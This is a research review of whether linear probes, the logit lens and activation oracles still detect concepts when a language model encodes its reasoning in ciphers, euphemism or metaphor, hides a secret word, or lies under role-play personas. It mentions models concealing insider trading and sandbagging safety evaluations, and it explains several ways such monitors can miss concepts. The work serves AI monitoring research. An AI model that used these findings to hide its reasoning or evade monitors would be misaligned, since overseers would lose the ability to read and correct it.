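Writing single words is a weak test of whether a model can hide its reasoning. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a model to write its entire chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer, in ROT-13. They had to train it because none of the open models they tried reasoned legibly in ROT-13 when asked, even on a question as simple as the capital of Hawaii.

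The researchers collected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's responses to ordinary user prompts. They converted the reasoning in each response to ROT-13 and left the final answer in English. They then fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples using low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

The test had 50 two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, the model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for small spelling errors, its encoded reasoning named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. These figures are approximate because the answer key has mistakes. For example, it gives Georgia as the birthplace of Ralph Bunche, who was born in Detroit, and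 New York as the birthplace of Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England.

The model's answers depended more on how accurately it had spelled the state's name than on how accurately it had spelled the person's. This is some evidence that the model used what it had written in cipher, although a model of this size may also know many of the answers without writing anything down.

Fang and Marks then tried to read the reasoning from the activations. For each encoded word, they measured how much probability the logit lens gave to its English translation at each layer. The probability peaked around layer 58 of 80. They compared this to the semantic hub in multilingual models.

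To reconstruct whole passages, they took the logit lens's top token at each step and dropped repeated words. For one question, the resulting text began "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". They gave the text to a small model, Llama-8B, told it the text was corrupted and asked for a legible version. A larger model, Llama-70B, then compared that version with the true reasoning and scored their similarity from 0 to 10.

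Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54–62 made little difference, but keeping only the tokens above a confidence threshold gave a clear improvement. Fang and Marks also had the grader compare the reasoning from two randomly chosen questions. This comparison matters because all 50 questions have the same form, so any two passages of reasoning will be somewhat alike. The comparison does not account for facts that the small model could have guessed. Given "Roosevelt" and "capital", for example, the model could supply "Albany" without using the activations.

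Fang and Marks call the method unsupervised because it produces a reconstruction without the cipher's key. But they found that layer 58 was best by comparing the logit lens's output with the true reasoning. Someone without the key would have to try many layers and pick the one that gave the most sensible English, which seems feasible for ROT-13.

### A plain-text probe on encoded reasoning

The logit lens shows that English words are recoverable, but a monitor needs to know whether a direction found in plain text still works. Fang and Marks tested this too. For each person or state *C*, they recorded the activation at the end of its name in plain English and subtracted the activations for random words:

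*p*_C = *h*(*C*) − *h*(random words)

They then computed the cosine similarity between *p*_C and the activation at every token of the encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked near the encoded mentions of the concept, well above a random control. The difference was greatest around layer 20 and declined slowly in later layers. If the cipher had moved the concept to an unrelated direction, the similarity would not have changed when the reasoning reached "Sally Ride" in ROT-13.

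The probes worked best almost 40 layers earlier than the logit lens. A likely reason is that the logit lens, unlike a probe, can detect a concept only once the model has begun to turn it into a particular word. A monitor that relied on the logit lens alone could miss concepts that the model never begins to turn into words.

This is direct evidence that a concept can keep much of its direction when a model writes in cipher, but it covers only names of people and states, which may be easier to detect than deception or harmful intent. Fang and Marks also report similarities rather than recall or AUROC. They do not compare the encoded reasoning with the same reasoning in English, so the cipher could have weakened the signal considerably and still left a visible peak.

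Their main reservation is that the model learned from translations of its own English reasoning, and low-rank fine-tuning changes it only slightly, so the easiest thing for it to learn may have been to reason as before and convert the words at the end. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for correct answers and can develop its own way of reaching them. They expect that a code that emerged this way might be more complex and less closely tied to English. Their results do not show whether a probe would work on such a code.

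### Before and after a model learns a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested what happens to a probe when a model learns to read a cipher. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect conversations that seek help with biological weapons. Their main probe gives each token a linear score and averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens. It then averages the eight highest window scores, so evidence of harm has to appear in several places in a conversation for the probe to detect it.

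They put the test prompts into five ciphers that are rare in training text and scored them with the original model. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each cipher, using enciphered conversations and worked examples of the rules, and scored the same prompts again. They did not retrain the probe.

| Cipher | AUROC, model untrained on the cipher | AUROC, model trained on the cipher |
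|---|---|---|
| Letters as numeric codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters reordered within words | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Letters as grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Each letter replaced by another | 0.615 | 0.987 |

On plain text, the AUROC was 0.999. Three other probe designs gave similar results, from 0.57 to 0.67 before training and from 0.96 to 0.99 after it. In the evidence on re-encoding, this is the clearest case of a concept being absent from the model's representations. The prompts and the probe were the same before and after training, so the low initial scores occurred because the model could not read the text. Once it could, it represented harmful content along a direction close enough to the original one for the old probe to detect it.

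Even the untrained model scored somewhat above 0.5. Swapping neighbouring letters leaves short words nearly readable, which may explain why that cipher has the highest score in the first column. The other ciphers still preserve differences in length and layout, which may help the probe because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different sources.

The cipher test also seems to have been easy. Averaged over two biology test sets, the same probe had a plain-text AUROC of 0.982, lower than the 0.999 in the cipher experiment. One of those sets contains harmless conversations about biology, while the harmless examples in the other are general chat. If the cipher test used the set with general chat, as the higher score suggests, a probe could do well by detecting biology rather than harmful intent. The same problem may affect a language test in the study, where a probe trained only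 on English scored 0.997 on conversations in other languages.

AUROC also stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount. He and colleagues do not report how many enciphered prompts the probe would flag at a threshold chosen on plain text, so a monitor with a fixed threshold might have done worse than the table suggests.

### A plain-text probe that did poorly

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It tests whether a probe can detect harmful use when a customer has taught a model a cipher through a company's fine-tuning service. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, some for harmless tasks and others to handle harmful requests in cipher. They trained a single linear probe on the last token's activations at layer 32, pooled across all the copies set aside for training. Most of the middle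 layers worked about equally well.

A probe whose training set included four ciphers detected 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful prompts encoded in three other ciphers, one of which belonged to a family that was not in the training set. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success on unseen ciphers. Adding one cipher family to the training set improved detection greatly, and each further family helped a little more.

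The plain-text probe comes closest to a true case, in which the probe misses a concept that the model is using. The fine-tuned models could answer the enciphered requests, so they must have recovered what the requests were about. The concept's absence therefore cannot explain the probe's misses, though it can explain the misses on He and colleagues' untrained model.

The improvement from adding ciphers is harder to interpret because every enciphered prompt used to train or test the probe was harmful, even though the researchers taught the models each cipher with harmless text. The probe could do well by detecting only that a prompt was enciphered, which would also explain why one family of ciphers helped so much with the others. Such a probe would flag harmless enciphered prompts too. The researchers instead take the improvement as a sign that the probe learned a representation of harm that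 doesn't depend on any particular cipher.

The probe's training examples also came from different models. The enciphered harmful examples came from copies fine-tuned on ciphers, while the harmless ones came from copies fine-tuned on harmless tasks. If the two kinds of fine-tuning changed the activations differently, the probe could have learned to tell the copies apart. Running the probe on harmless enciphered prompts in the cipher-trained copies would test both explanations.

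### Why the two results differ

He et al. found that a probe trained on plain text also works on enciphered text once the model can read the cipher, while *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* found that such a probe works poorly. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | He and colleagues | *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* |
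|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Fine-tuning taught | the cipher | the cipher and answers to harmful requests |
| Harmful content | biological weapons | many kinds |
| Part of the text scored | the whole conversation | the last token |
| Probe tested on harmless prompts in cipher | apparently yes | no |
| Measure | AUROC | accuracy at a threshold |

The difference could come from the choice of measure alone. If switching to a cipher lowers all the probe's scores by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but fewer harmful prompts score above a threshold chosen on plain text. When all the enciphered test prompts are harmful, accuracy equals recall, so it falls too. Both results could then be true of the same model and probe, and a new threshold would correct the drop in accuracy.

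The fine-tuning may also be a cause, because training a model to comply with harmful requests may weaken or rotate its representation of harm. A new threshold would then recover only part of the loss. The choice of token could also matter. A model may represent harm at tokens in the middle of an enciphered prompt but carry little of that information to the last token, and He and colleagues' probe would detect the earlier signal. Finally, it may be easier to train a probe to detect one narrow subject than many kinds of harm.

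Neither study distinguishes between these explanations, so the disagreement is unresolved. The most useful next step would be to measure the plain-text probe's AUROC on harmful and harmless enciphered prompts in the 70B models. A high AUROC would suggest an offset, and a low one would suggest attenuation, rotation or a signal stored at another token.

### A hundred directions for harm

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* also examines how many directions in a model's activations carry information about harm. The researchers trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, including prompts outside the training set, and performance stayed above chance until about the 300th. Adding some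 of these directions to the activations changed whether the model refused a harmful request.

The researchers conclude that harm occupies a subspace with many directions, and that a probe that reads only one of them may miss harmful content that lies along the others. If so, a model could encode the concept in many directions at right angles to the one a monitor reads.

But repeated removal can find many directions even when there is only one underlying difference. Let *δ* be the vector between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one, and suppose that the fitted probe lies at an angle *φ* to it. Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of length

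|*δ*| sin *φ*

A probe that points exactly along *δ* removes the whole difference. A probe at 80 degrees to *δ* leaves 98% of it. If each later probe is also at 80 degrees to what is left, 22% of the difference remains after 100 rounds. Probes fitted by logistic regression can point far from *δ*, so the count of 100 depends on the fitting method as well as the model.

The same mismatch between harmful and harmless prompts affects this experiment. If many of the harmful prompts are in cipher and none of the harmless ones are, the two groups differ in almost everything about their tokens, and that difference could spread over many directions. The experiment also shows that the directions carry overlapping information on the same prompts. A probe would miss a concept only if the concept's signal left the probed direction and remained in the others, which the researchers did not test.

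### Reasoning in 28 ciphers

In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) trained and prompted up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while writing their reasoning in one of 28 ciphers. A model's accuracy on the problems could fall significantly even when it could accurately translate the cipher into English. Leading models reasoned well in ROT-13 but struggled with less familiar ciphers. Reasoning performance correlated with how common the cipher was in the model's training text, and additional fine-tuning improved it only slowly.

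The gap may exist partly because errors build up during reasoning. Each step depends on reading the earlier ones correctly, whereas a mistake in translating one word does little damage to the next. If a model had a 98% chance of writing and rereading each step correctly, it would get through 50 steps without an error only 36% of the time. Enciphered text also breaks into more tokens than English, so Fang and Marks had to cut their converted training examples to 2,048 tokens.

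Guo and colleagues conclude that enciphered reasoning may be an ineffective way for current models to avoid having their reasoning read. Models reason well only in familiar ciphers, and evidence suggests that in one of these, ROT-13, the model represents the content much as it does in English before converting it. A plain-text probe is therefore likely to still work on the ciphers that impair a model's reasoning least.

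Models may be getting better at working in cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compared Llama models of different sizes on a set of science questions and found that the gap in performance between plain text and cipher was smaller for larger models. The 8B model reasoned poorly in cipher, and even the 70B model could not learn two ciphers that were more secure well enough for the researchers to use them. Newer models may reason better in cipher and learn more secure ciphers, which would make more codes usable but would not show how the models represent them internally.

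The least understood cases are those in which a model only partly decodes a text. If it recognises the subject but loses the details, its activations may contain only a weak version of the concept, and a probe might miss content that the model understood well enough to act on. He et al. measured their probe before the model had learned each cipher and again after 1,000 training steps. Measuring the probe's recall and the model's decoding accuracy at intervals between those two points would show whether the model can act on a harmful request before the probe can detect it.

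## Metaphor, euphemism and words left unsaid

A euphemism or a metaphor gives ordinary words a different meaning, whereas translation or a cipher replaces nearly all of the words. In "her grandfather passed away", every word is common and none means death on its own. A model can easily read such text, but it must infer the intended sense from context, and the ordinary sense may stay in the activations alongside the intended one.

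Suppose that the intended meaning adds a vector *m* to the activation, and that whatever remains of the literal sense adds a vector *l*. The probe's score is then:

*s* = *w* · *m* + *w* · *l* + *b*

If the probe detects food and the text mentions a hot dog, a remnant of the literal meaning of "dog" could lower the score even though the model understands the phrase. The term *w* · *l* acts as an offset that can vary between expressions, unlike the offset between two languages, so a single new threshold would not correct it.

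### Kinds of coded language

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, classified coded language by how a reader recovers the hidden meaning. They used earlier classifications and posts from TikTok and Bluesky to define 11 classes, divided into 33 finer types. Some classes cover ciphers, translation, respellings, abbreviations and emoji. In four classes, the writer mostly keeps a familiar expression and changes what it refers to.

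| Class | How the reader recovers the meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigned sign | has learned the new meaning | "9" for "a parent is watching" |
| Alias | knows the nickname | "The Rock" for Dwayne Johnson |
| Circumlocution, including euphemism | infers it, or knows the phrase | "passed away" for "died" |
| Metaphor and metonymy | sees a likeness or an association | "a cold reception" for an unfriendly one |

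Dictionaries list "passed away", so a model has probably learned it as a phrase with its own meaning. A code that a few people agreed on last week is not in the training text, so the model can work out its meaning only if the context gives enough clues. Otherwise the model does not represent the concept, as with a cipher it cannot read.

Firoozfar and colleagues also measured how often language models notice coded language. They had two annotators label 2,000 posts and asked three models to find the coded expressions. With a basic instruction and four examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected 65% of the posts that used circumlocution and 73% of those that used metaphor or metonymy. Adding descriptions of the 11 classes to the prompt raised these figures to 76% and 93%, although only 45 posts were in the metaphor class. The model also wrongly flagged more of the ordinary posts, up from about 7%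 to 10%.

The model's weights were the same in both conditions. Either the descriptions helped the model work out the hidden meanings, or the model had already represented them and the descriptions only changed what it reported. A model's failure to point out a euphemism therefore does not prove that the concept is absent from its activations.

### A familiar word with a new meaning

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, trained a linear probe to separate nouns for food, such as "steak" and "bacon", from nouns for animals, such as "poodle" and "kitten". He then applied it to the word "dog" in "hot dog" and "cold dog". In three small models (Phi-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B), the probe gave "dog" a probability of at least 0.99 of being food in "hot dog" and at most 0.01 in "cold dog". A probe trained on plain names of foods therefore still detected food at a word that usually names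 an animal.

This is a good result for probes, but it comes from one phrase. "Hot dog" is so common that a model may treat it as a single word. "Hot" also often describes food, so the adjective alone might raise the probe's score. Running the probe on "hot poodle" would show by how much. A new metaphor or an invented code would give the model much weaker cues.

Tuomi also examined how the two senses compete in Phi-2. He built an axis for edibility by subtracting the average activation for objects, such as rocks and chairs, from the average for foods. He built a second axis, for being a pet, by subtracting the same object average from the average for pets. He then ran the prompt "The cold dog was" and moved its activation towards that of "The hot dog was" along one axis or both. The table gives the probability of food words as a share of the combined probability of food and animal words.

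| Layer | More edible | Less like a pet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At layer 20, the model continued with food only when the new sense was strong and the old one was weak. A high score on a probe for edibility therefore does not show that the model acts on the intended meaning, because the literal sense could still determine the output. Tuomi warns that the two axes overlap (their cosine is 0.37) and that this kind of intervention can seem to reveal a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

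Whether a probe detects a concept also depends on the layer and token position it reads. Tuomi took the "hot dog" prompt and replaced activations at one position with those from the "cold dog" prompt. At layer 2, replacing the activation at "dog" made the model continue with "panting heavily". At layer 20, the same replacement had little effect, because the model had already copied the food meaning to the next word, "was". Replacing the activation at "was" had little effect at layer 2 but completely removed the food meaning at layer 20. A probe at "was" in the earliest layers would therefore read the activation before the model had copied the food meaning there.

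The logit lens was less sensitive than the probe. Tuomi applied it to the difference between the activations for "hot dog" and "cold dog", which cancels what the two prompts share. At the word "dog", food words reached the top ten in Phi-2 but not in Pythia or Qwen2.5, although the probe was almost certain in all three. He estimates that a word stands out from chance only if its direction accounts for more than a fraction *f*\* of the vector's squared length:

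*f*\* = 2 ln(2*V*) / (*d* + 2 ln(2*V*))

Here *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *d* is the number of dimensions. For Phi-2 the threshold is 0.89%. At the word "dog" in layer 5, "fried" ranked first with only 0.6%, which is below that threshold, so even in Phi-2 the reading was weak. A probe can detect a concept even if it does not stand out as one particular word.

### Whether figurative language has a direction of its own

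If every figurative expression shifted activations the same way, an operator could measure that shift and correct for it. Tuomi looked for a common direction for this shift in Phi-2, using four adjectives. He wrote a literal and a figurative prompt for each adjective and measured the difference between their activations at the last word. For "cold", the ice in a bucket was extremely cold in the literal prompt, and the reception at a party was extremely cold in the figurative one.

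| Adjective | End of literal prompt | End of figurative prompt | Words favoured by the figurative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | "The temperature was" | "The atmosphere was" | tense, atmosphere, mood |
| sharp | "The blade was" | "The tone was" | tone, sarcastic, condescending |
| bright | "The light was" | "The child was" | proud, gifted, amazed |
| heavy | "The weight was" | "The mood was" | mood, tense, gloomy |

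The direction for each adjective was fairly stable across four pairs of sentences (cosines of 0.64 to 0.88), but the directions for different adjectives were less similar. Those for "cold" and "heavy", both used figuratively for emotion, had a cosine of 0.58, while "bright" had a cosine of at most 0.14 with any other. Tuomi then added the direction from figurative to literal "cold" to the prompt about a heavy mood, at three times its normal strength. The model continued with "below zero", whereas a common figurative axis should have moved the prompt towards physical weight. Tuomi concludes that the model has no single direction for figurative language, and suggests that a metaphor adds a roughly linear shift towards its own target domain.

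However, the design itself makes separate directions likely, because the two prompts in each pair also end with different nouns, and those nouns already name the domain. A model would predict "tense" after "The atmosphere was" even if the reception had been "long" rather than "cold". The similarity between "cold" and "heavy" may just reflect the similarity between "atmosphere" and "mood". The experiment needs a control that keeps the final sentences but removes the metaphors.

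Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, reached a different conclusion with larger models. They showed each model four labelled sentences, then asked it to label another as literal or metaphorical. The sentences were short, such as "The coffee is warm" and "The welcome is warm", and covered eight domains, including temperature, light, taste and texture. Activations at the full stop after the sentence strongly influenced the label. In plots of these activations, a straight line could roughly separate literal sentences from metaphorical ones.

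To find out whether the models used this difference, Li and colleagues ran an interchange test. They took the activation *h* from one sentence and replaced a small part of it with the same part of an activation *h*ₛ typical of the opposite kind:

*h*_new = *h* − *RR*ᵀ*h* + *RR*ᵀ*h*ₛ

The columns of *R* are 16 or 32 perpendicular directions, and *RR*ᵀ*h* is the part of *h* in the space they span. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained *R* so that the swap would change the model's label. Interchange accuracy is the share of held-out sentences whose label changed as intended.

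The last column of the table comes from a harder test. The researchers asked each model to explain the meaning of an adjective used literally, and applied the swap at five times its normal strength to every token the model wrote. They used another language model to judge whether the explanation had become figurative.

| Model | Directions swapped | Interchange accuracy | Explanations turned figurative |
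|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32 | 0.843 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.830 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 0.807 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.793 | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.711 | 19% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16 | 0.691 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32 | 0.640 | 28% |

In one successful case, Llama-3.1-8B explained the "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and unfriendly". Turning figurative explanations into literal ones was harder, with success rates of 9% to 19%. Li and colleagues suggest that the directions they found may be specific to the labelling task, and that the models may use different directions when they write.

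A single *R* trained on all eight domains had higher interchange accuracy than separate ones trained on each domain, which Li and colleagues take as evidence for a general concept of metaphor. The shared *R* had more training data, so they repeated the comparison in Gemma-2-9B with equal amounts. The shared *R* still did better in six domains, though one of the gains was within the margin of error. It did worse for light and temperature, the domains of Tuomi's "bright" and "cold".

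The shared *R* also does not imply a single figurative axis, because 16 directions could include a separate one for each of eight domains. A different experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence for a single axis. They computed one difference-of-means direction from noun metaphors, such as "The book is a puzzle", and used it to push literal adjective sentences towards the metaphoric label. In Llama-3.1-8B, this closed 67% of the gap between the model's average answers for literal and metaphorical sentences. A direction computed from adjective sentences closed 47%.

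Both studies could be right, because the tasks differ. A model that has to label sentences needs a common signal for "metaphoric", while a model that continues a text needs the particular meaning. Monitored models usually aren't labelling metaphors, so Tuomi's setting is closer to a monitor's, although his evidence is weaker. An operator also couldn't use a general figurative direction to work out what a metaphor means. The direction would matter mainly if it overlapped with a harm probe's direction, as the features for some languages do.

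A third study concerns when the model reworks a word's meaning. Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, compared the same word in literal and figurative sentences, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". They followed the word's activation through the layers along one direction, chosen to bring out the contrast. They then used a wavelet transform, which separates changes confined to a layer or two from changes spread over many. If *p*ⱼ is the share of the signal's energy at scale *j* near a given layer, their measure is the entropy:

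*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

Higher values of *H* mean that the changes are spread over more scales. Figurative words had higher values than literal ones in every model tested, from 124 million to 20 billion parameters, mostly in the early to middle layers. This suggests that the model reworks the word in those layers, and that a probe placed earlier might mostly detect the literal sense. But multiplying every change by the same number leaves *H* unchanged, so *H* does not measure how strong the intended meaning becomes.

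None of these studies runs a probe for deception or harmful intent on euphemisms or analogies. Tuomi's comparison of "hot dog" and "cold dog" suggests how a researcher could do so. For a probe that detects dismissal from a job, the test would need four kinds of sentence:

| | Dismissal | No dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | "The manager dismissed her" | "The manager praised her" |
| Wording of the euphemism | "The manager let her go" | "The manager let her go home early" |

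The probe's scores should differ between the two columns in both rows. A smaller gap in the second row would mean that the probe detects the concept less strongly when it is expressed as a euphemism.

### A word the model may not say

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B on a version of this game. Each copy had one secret word: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Cooperative copies learned to give clues, and strict copies learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. For each word and style, they trained one copy on the game alone and another on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat.

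The models usually did not reveal the secret word. Among the cooperative models trained on the mix, 0.7% to 6.3% of replies to requests for a hint contained it.

Bersia and Gaintseva then trained linear probes to identify each model's secret word from its activations, averaged over the reply. With six possible labels, the five words and "no secret", guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Accuracy was at least 99.6% when the models gave hints. When they answered unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?", it was still between 98.3% and 99.7%, depending on the layer. It was 100% when the researchers fixed the reply to a neutral phrase such as "Okay, got it."

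These figures do not establish that the secret word is always present in the activations, because the probes may have detected which model wrote a reply, as the probe for cipher-trained Llama models may have done. Replies from the same 20 models appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could learn to identify each model from fine-tuning changes unrelated to the secret word, and learn the label that goes with it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can usually sort 20 tight clusters into any five groups, so the probes might have done equally well if the researchers had assigned the words to the models at random. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the off-topic result does not show that the models were using the word.

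Accuracy also remained high when probes were trained on one kind of model and tested on another, for example trained on cooperative models and tested on strict ones. This rules out a fingerprint unique to one model as the explanation. But the strict models' training data included the cooperative clues for the same word, so models with the same secret may share part of their fingerprint. This test also left out the off-topic replies.

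Bersia and Gaintseva looked for the secret word with the logit lens, which does not require a trained probe. They averaged each fine-tuned model's activations, subtracted the original model's average on the same kind of prompt, and checked whether the word appeared in the difference. An arbitrary fingerprint would not be expected to favour a particular word such as "moon". In the cooperative models, the secret word ranked high when they gave hints and remained accessible when they had to think of it without revealing it. It was much harder to find in off-topic replies, where some results were close to those for shuffled labels. The near-perfect probe accuracy on those replies is therefore poor evidence that the word itself was active.

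Better evidence for an unspoken word comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. One oracle was trained only on the original Qwen3-8B, so it could not have learned features specific to the fine-tuned models. It named the secret word from 93% of the cooperative models' hints. The hints partly give the word away, but the oracle still performed well when the reply was a fixed neutral phrase. In that case, it must have used information that was not in the reply.

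With cooperative models trained on the game alone, the secret word's median rank in the oracle's late layers was between 1 and 3 for hints, but between 1,411 and about 61,700 for off-topic replies. So the models probably represent the word when they need it for the game and much less, if at all, otherwise.

These results are only indirect evidence about how well a monitor would work, because Bersia and Gaintseva trained their probes on models that were hiding the words. An operator would more likely have a probe trained on text that mentions the concept openly. The logit lens is the closest substitute for such a probe, because its direction for "leaf" comes from the model's ordinary use of the word. Its success on hints suggests that a probe trained on open mentions might also work on them.

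An oracle trained on the activations of a model hiding "leaf" became worse at reading that word, though Bersia and Gaintseva had expected it to become better. The table gives recovery rates for cooperative models trained on the game alone, averaged over the five words and all types of prompt.

| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
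| a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

One possible reason is that the secret word affected the activations throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The information still seems to reach the oracle. Removing the changes that training had made to layers 18–23 raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Linear probes on the oracle's own activations could also identify the word, but they may have relied on the same fingerprints.

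The blind spot comes from the oracle, not the model whose activations it interprets. Bersia and Gaintseva trained another model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", then gave activations from its hints to both specialised oracles. The oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011, compared with 0.069 from the oracle trained on a "moon" model. For "moon", the averages were 0.239 and 0.143 respectively. An operator who uses an oracle as a second monitor could therefore miss a concept because of how the oracle was trained, even when the activations contain it.

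## Probes tested on styles and topics they were not trained on

A linear probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the deceptive examples also share an instruction, a tone or a kind of sentence, the probe can learn that cue along with the concept, or instead of it. The probe can then give a low score to a new input that lacks the cue, even though the model still represents the concept and nobody has tried to hide it.

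### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on two simple datasets. One paired each factual statement with both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest. The other contained short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They then tested the probes in realistic settings, including ones in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

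The AUROC of at least 0.96 in these tests is impressive because insider trading has little in common with the training examples. The recall of 95–99% depends more on the choice of comparison text, because the threshold was set using chat unrelated to deception. The false-positive rate could be much higher on honest answers given under unusual instructions, or on fiction about liars. The researchers consider the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

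The two groups of examples in the instruction dataset also differ in several ways, and the probe could learn any combination of them. An instruction to be dishonest may create an intention to deceive, but it also mentions dishonesty and conflicts with the model's training to be honest.

### How a cue changes the score

Suppose that the concept adds a vector *c* to the activation and the cue adds a vector *k*. In the training data, the positive examples have both and the negative examples have neither. The average gap between their scores is:

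*w* · *c* + *w* · *k*

Training favors a large gap, whether it comes from the concept or the cue. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the gap was 2, the threshold 1 and the standard deviation 0.5. If the concept contributes 0.6 of that gap and the cue 1.4, the probe behaves as follows on new inputs.

| Where the cue occurs | Average score with the concept | Average score without it | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
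|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with the concept, as in training | 2 | 0 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Nowhere | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 | 21% | 2% |
| Everywhere | 2 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 98% | 79% |
| Only without the concept | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 21% | 79% |

The vector *c* is the same in every row, so the model's encoding of the concept has not changed. But a researcher who saw only the scores could mistake the second row for attenuation, and the third for attenuation with an upward offset. Retraining the probe on inputs without the cue would turn *w* towards *c*, which would look like rotation. In the last row the probe ranks most inputs the wrong way round, which puts its AUROC below 0.5. Attenuation, offset and absence would not cause this except by chance.

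A researcher can find out whether the probe or the encoding caused the failure by training a new probe on data where the cue no longer correlates with the concept, then testing it on a type of input still missing from that data. If the new probe works where the old one failed, the concept had a usable direction all along. Adding the new type of input to the training data is a weaker test, because the new probe could succeed even if the concept had moved to a direction at right angles to the old one. It could point halfway between the two directions and detect the concept in both types of input.

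### Deception probes under role-play

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran this kind of test on eight earlier probes, including rebuilt versions of those by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They had models answer factual questions as 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth. The false answers came from the personas and the true ones from the default assistant.

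When each answer followed its own system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the label could be predicted from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. In a separate test of obedience, they asked for a sum with the result in square brackets and compared a wrong answer in square brackets with a right answer in round brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

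| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | False answer obeys, true one does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Von Klinski | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on the obedience test except one, whose designers had deliberately reversed its direction. This matches the last row of the worked example, with disobedience as the cue here. In ordinary training data, a dishonest answer tends to violate what the model has learned to do, so a probe can learn to detect the violation.

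Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. They added questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the true answer was improbable and went against the prompt. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since its training data had the same structure. Its score of 0.976 on personas is stronger evidence, because its training data contained no personas. Llama evidently still represented which answer was true, along a direction that a linear probe could learn from plain facts. For this model, the earlier probes failed mostly because of their training data.

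It is less clear how much of that failure matters for detecting deception. In the study, an answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes. A flat-earther character who calls the Earth flat is not trying to mislead anyone, so a probe for the intention to deceive could reasonably not flag the statement. In the test with a shared prompt, the researchers also inserted the true answers into a conversation where the model would not have given them.

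Removing the known cues may not be enough either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduced a probe that reads a model's activations after the model is asked whether it has just lied. On Gemma 4, von Klinski and colleagues found that this probe performed almost perfectly on the obedience test and two other tests for cues, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The probe was probably relying on some other cue. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models, and all four did better on more capable models. They still conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

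### Eight writing styles

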